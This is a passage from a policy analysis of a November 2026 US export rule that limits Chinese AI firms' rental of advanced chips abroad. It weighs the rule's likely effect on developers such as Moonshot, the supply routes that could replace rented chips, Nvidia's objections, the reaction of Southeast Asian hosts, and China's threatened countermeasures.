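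A lawsuit would be difficult in any case, because the 2018 Act protects BIS from the usual challenges, including complaints that it did not consult the public first. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. But the companies with the most to lose are data center operators that need BIS to approve their licenses, so they have good reason to complain through a trade association instead. By early December 2026, no lawsuit against the rule had become public, nor had any further BIS guidance on how to count capacity or identify a recommendation system.

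Supporters of tighter controls in Congress welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee describes the rule as blocking Chinese AI firms from remote access. This overstates the rule's reach, since Chinese companies can still rent small clusters abroad, large ones in the United States, and any cluster for which BIS grants a license.

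## What cutting off rented chips is expected to do

Supporters of the November rule expect it to slow China's AI companies. Nvidia and some industry analysts think the US will lose more than it gains. By early December 2026 the rule was three weeks old and much of the evidence about its effects came from anonymous sources, so the predictions were still based largely on estimates of how many chips China can get elsewhere.

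### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

The House Select Committee on the CCP argued in April 2026 that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things it gets from abroad: chipmaking equipment, rented chips, memory and capabilities copied from American models. Because the committee was describing the loss of all four together, its claim is little evidence of what losing rented chips alone would do.

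The committee reports that Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and run simpler work on Chinese chips at home. If so, the rented chips, which provide somewhat more than a third of China's total computing power, matter more for training than that share suggests.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the same Reuters story.

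The forecast can be compared with the supply estimates. Suppose that each release takes a fixed amount of computing and that nothing else holds it up. If a company loses a share *s* of its chips, then:

new interval = old interval ÷ (1 − *s*)

For six months to become twelve, *s*, the share of work done abroad, has to be one half. At 36%, ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, six months would become about nine and a half. Moonshot's forecast is therefore plausible for a company that does at least half its work abroad, but too pessimistic for an average Chinese developer. ByteDance and Alibaba also own many chips.

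Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 chips from Alibaba, but nobody has said publicly where those chips are. If they are in China, the rule would not affect Moonshot's largest known source of computing, and a doubling would look less likely.

Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, in the week the US announced the rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end of October, a B300, the type of GPU in a GB300, rented for $7.72 an hour. At that rate, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, though a long lease would probably have had a lower rate. That many chips is around ten times the rule's threshold and could finish the 10^25-operation training run from the earlier example in five weeks.

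The other reported delay is weaker evidence. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The rule is unlikely to have caused the missed date, because it took effect only on November 19. The same person thought the rule could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

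### What could replace the rented chips

Chinese companies rented between 670,000 and about a million H100-equivalents abroad before the rule, according to estimates by King and ChinaTalk. To replace them, the companies would need chips beyond those they would have had anyway. Huawei would have made its existing chips whether or not ByteDance could rent in Malaysia, so those chips don't fill the gap.

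That output is also fairly small. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the Select Committee. Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to an H100. At that rate Huawei would need more than three years to match even King's lower figure. It may well be producing more by now, but every chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and the committee wrote in April that China's main memory maker, CXMT, was not yet mass-producing it.

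Licensed H200s could fill more of the gap, and sooner. By July, BIS had approved licenses worth roughly $10 billion, enough for about 330,000 chips at the roughly $30,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid for H200 servers. The Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese companies, because Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But very few had shipped as of July.

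Smuggling may be the largest alternative. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s. This is near the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips and almost double Epoch AI's median estimate.

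Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. A large gap is not suspicious in itself, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

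Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If the average server cost $400,000 and held eight Blackwell chips, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. This is an upper-end estimate, because some of the servers could hold older chips or none. At that level, smugglers would have brought in nearly as much computing power in one year as King's lower bound for all rentals. The rule also targets this route by requiring licenses for five countries.

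| Possible replacement | H100-equivalents | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | At most about 200,000 a year at the 2025 rate | Memory and manufacturing capacity; most would exist anyway |
| Licensed H200s | About 330,000 to 400,000 | Very few had shipped by July 2026 |
| Smuggled servers | Up to about 550,000 in 2026 | New licenses for Southeast Asia, enforcement |
| Rentals in the United States | Unknown | American surveillance, a possible new law |

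The last of these is the easiest legally. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead, and the November rule has that gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A company would have to accept that American intelligence agencies could watch it more easily, and that Congress might end the arrangement within weeks through the defense bill.

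Developers can also try to do more with fewer chips. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is right, GLM-5.4 needs much less memory to run than those models and perhaps less computing to train. But a company with twice the chips gets about twice the benefit from the same efficient method. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, which lets American competitors use them.

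SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training home and serve users from chips overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This would reverse the pattern the Select Committee described. The shift makes some sense under the rule, because a company can serve users from many small, unconnected clusters below the threshold but can't easily train a large model that way.

These figures suggest a delay of months for the companies that rent most, and probably a shorter one for those that own chips or can get H200s. They don't suggest that China would drop out of the competition. The estimate depends most on the amount of smuggling, which is also the figure analysts know least about.

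### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia argues that it has already forfeited the Chinese market and that tighter controls could cost it the rest of Asia.

The first half is mostly true of direct sales, since few H200s had shipped, but less true of Chinese demand. Megaspeed paid about $52,000 per chip for complete GB300 racks, or $21,000 per H100-equivalent, and about $30,000 for each H200. At those prices, the hardware behind King's lower bound would have cost between $14 billion and $20 billion. Server makers kept part of that, but Nvidia was still earning a great deal from Chinese AI companies through intermediaries, and the rule threatens that business.

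Data centers in Asia would need something else to buy for the second half to come true. Tan says foreign-owned data centers could switch to Chinese chips because checking customers costs money and drives some of them away, and their countries could gradually adopt Chinese technical standards too. Tan also notes that Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so Nvidia is unlikely to lose much of the Asian market to it in 2027. The risk grows if Chinese production catches up while the restrictions remain.

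Nvidia also contends that access to its chips ties foreign developers to American technology, and there is good evidence for this. Most Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, according to the Select Committee, and the Chinese alternatives are split among a dozen chipmakers with incompatible software. Cutting off rentals gives those companies another reason to switch. But Beijing was already pressing them to use domestic chips, so keeping the rentals might only have slowed the switch. According to Tan, supporters of controls reply that access doesn't make developers loyal and only gives competitors time to catch up.

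SemiAnalysis defended rentals more broadly on November 12, four days before the rule. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argues that American start-ups benefit from the open research Chinese labs do on these chips, and that Nvidia and AMD rely on engineers in China to develop hardware and software. The research argument applies fairly directly to rentals, since a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, but the argument about engineers does not, because Nvidia can employ people in Shanghai whether or not Tencent rents GPUs in Johor. The article also supports other restrictions, including those on chipmaking equipment in the MATCH Act.

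### The rental market after the rule

Data centers in Asia began looking for American customers almost at once. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, a firm that tracks rental prices, said they are "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The B300 rental price tracked by the firm fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

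A 7% drop in price is small for a market that was losing some of its largest customers. Other companies apparently want the chips at close to the old price. This helps the operators, and also American AI developers, who can rent computing power that would otherwise have gone to their Chinese competitors. But prices could fall further. Operators with existing Chinese customers have until February 17 to get a license, so many of the affected chips may not be on the market yet.

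SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may not be lost, since delayed contracts may still go ahead and operators may sell the capacity from canceled ones to other customers.

Suppliers have been more cautious than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop sending them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told some buyers in the region that even their existing orders can't be shipped. A complete halt goes further than a license requirement because it also affects data centers with no Chinese customers. It may be temporary, while suppliers work out whom they can safely serve.

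The same article says that some operators that had signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans for such projects on hold. Not all of this is due to the rule. On November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia. The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders.

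### Malaysia and the other host countries

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market for advanced chips in Southeast Asia, and she names financiers among the main losers from the rule. Malaysia has the most at stake. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Much of that investment serves customers other than Chinese companies, so the figure shows the industry's size, not how much the country could lose.

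Malaysia's government cooperated at first. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to clarify the restrictions, looked into alleged reexports of chips, and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

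Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This position is awkward because the country requirement exempts American companies and applies to those other investors.

Anwar can't make BIS grant those licenses. But Malaysia can decide how much to help with site visits, company records and police work, and BIS depends on that help to find out who uses a data center. Malaysia also has reasons not to push too far. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that Southeast Asia has drawn billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology companies. According to Tan, American cloud companies alone are investing more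 than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Singapore was already working with Malaysia and the United States against smuggling before the rule came out. The positions of the governments of Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are less clear. Indonesia has lost the Moonshot deal, and Nscale's plan to serve Tencent there now needs a license. None of the large Chinese rentals that reporters have described is in Brazil, which BIS included because of the risk of smuggling.

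### Whether the US can watch rentals and switch them off

Patel and colleagues also make a security argument for rentals. They write that if Chinese labs use American chips outside China, the US can monitor what the labs are doing and cut off their access "almost instantly", which it can't do with chips in China. In *AI*, a commentary on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Parekh (2026) goes further and describes the Malaysian route as largely a system that the US government chose, for good reasons.

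Tan is more cautious, suggesting only that leaving the gap open may have had a strategic purpose. The disputes that stopped Commerce's earlier drafts would explain the gap just as well.

The monitoring argument is strongest for American providers. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't look at what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. Malaysian-owned operators are harder for the US government to reach, and Alibaba and ByteDance rented some of their largest clusters from such companies. After investigating Megaspeed for two years, American agents had not publicly established even where all its chips were.

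The November rule is the first real test of cutting off rentals, but it lets existing ones continue for 90 days. Under the earlier assumptions, the 249 racks in the Megaspeed records could complete about 20 training runs of 10^25 operations each in that time. An operator that ignores the deadline risks losing only its future supply of chips.

Host governments may act faster. Within a day of the US adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, Malaysia was advising its data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice concerned companies the US had already blacklisted, so it doesn't prove that Malaysia would do the same to Tencent.

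Even a fully effective way to cut off rented chips would come too late to stop a model that has already been trained. A company can download the weights within hours and publish them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. After that, cutting off the chips would not stop people from using the model or building on it. The US could still stop the company's next model and slow its service to customers. That is very useful when a model may be out of date in six months, but it doesn't help if the concern is one particular dangerous model.

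Tan also objects that if Washington cuts off rentals early for a modest gain, it can't threaten to do so later in a crisis. The rule preserves some of that threat, because BIS will consider licenses case by case and can become stricter or more lenient. By early December no license for a Chinese rental had become public, so nobody outside the government knew how strict BIS would be.

### Selling H200s while restricting rentals

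Before November, critics complained that the US stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the same ones. Tan gives this as the core argument for controlling cloud services. The rule largely resolves this complaint but could prompt the opposite one. BIS will now consider allowing H200 sales to a company in Shanghai, where the US can't get the chips back, while it restricts the same company's use of H200s in Malaysia.

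The administration argues that the sales keep China and other buyers dependent on American technology, a strategy Tan describes as export promotion. It allows sales of the H200 under conditions but does not allow sales of the newer generation of chips, Blackwell. Many of the rentals involved Blackwells, so on this view they undermined that restriction and the rule restores it.

This defense is stronger for a single chip than for a large order. A GB300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so a buyer can make up the difference by using more H200s, though this uses more electricity and complicates training. The 330,000 to 400,000 H200s discussed above would do as much of this arithmetic as 130,000 to 160,000 GB300s, at least seven times the number in Megaspeed's agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary.

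The Select Committee avoids the inconsistency by opposing both. It says that H200s for China use up memory and packaging capacity that American companies need, and it quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." The committee supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie exports to what China can produce for itself. Patel and colleagues, who favor rentals, are nearly as consistent, because their case depends on the chips staying outside China.

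The two policies fit together in one way, because if Chinese companies can't rent chips freely, a license to buy H200s becomes more valuable to them and Washington can ask for more in return. Tan made this point months before the rule. Washington has this leverage only if Beijing wants the chips, and the signs are mixed. Beijing approved some large purchases, but Tan calls its response lukewarm and says it was reportedly considering import restrictions of its own.

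### China's response

Two Chinese ministries responded on November 17, the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce said that the US had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and had departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry said it would take countermeasures if the US persisted.

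The threat was conditional, and the ministry also asked for a return to consultation. The threat came days before Xi and Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it may have been partly an opening position for the talks. No countermeasure aimed specifically at the rule was publicly known by early December.

China has an effective way to retaliate. When the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earth exports, partly in response to that move and partly in response to tariffs. According to Tan, China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs. Both governments then suspended their measures under the truce. The American suspension now ends on January 10, 2027, about five weeks before operators with Chinese customers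 must have their licenses.
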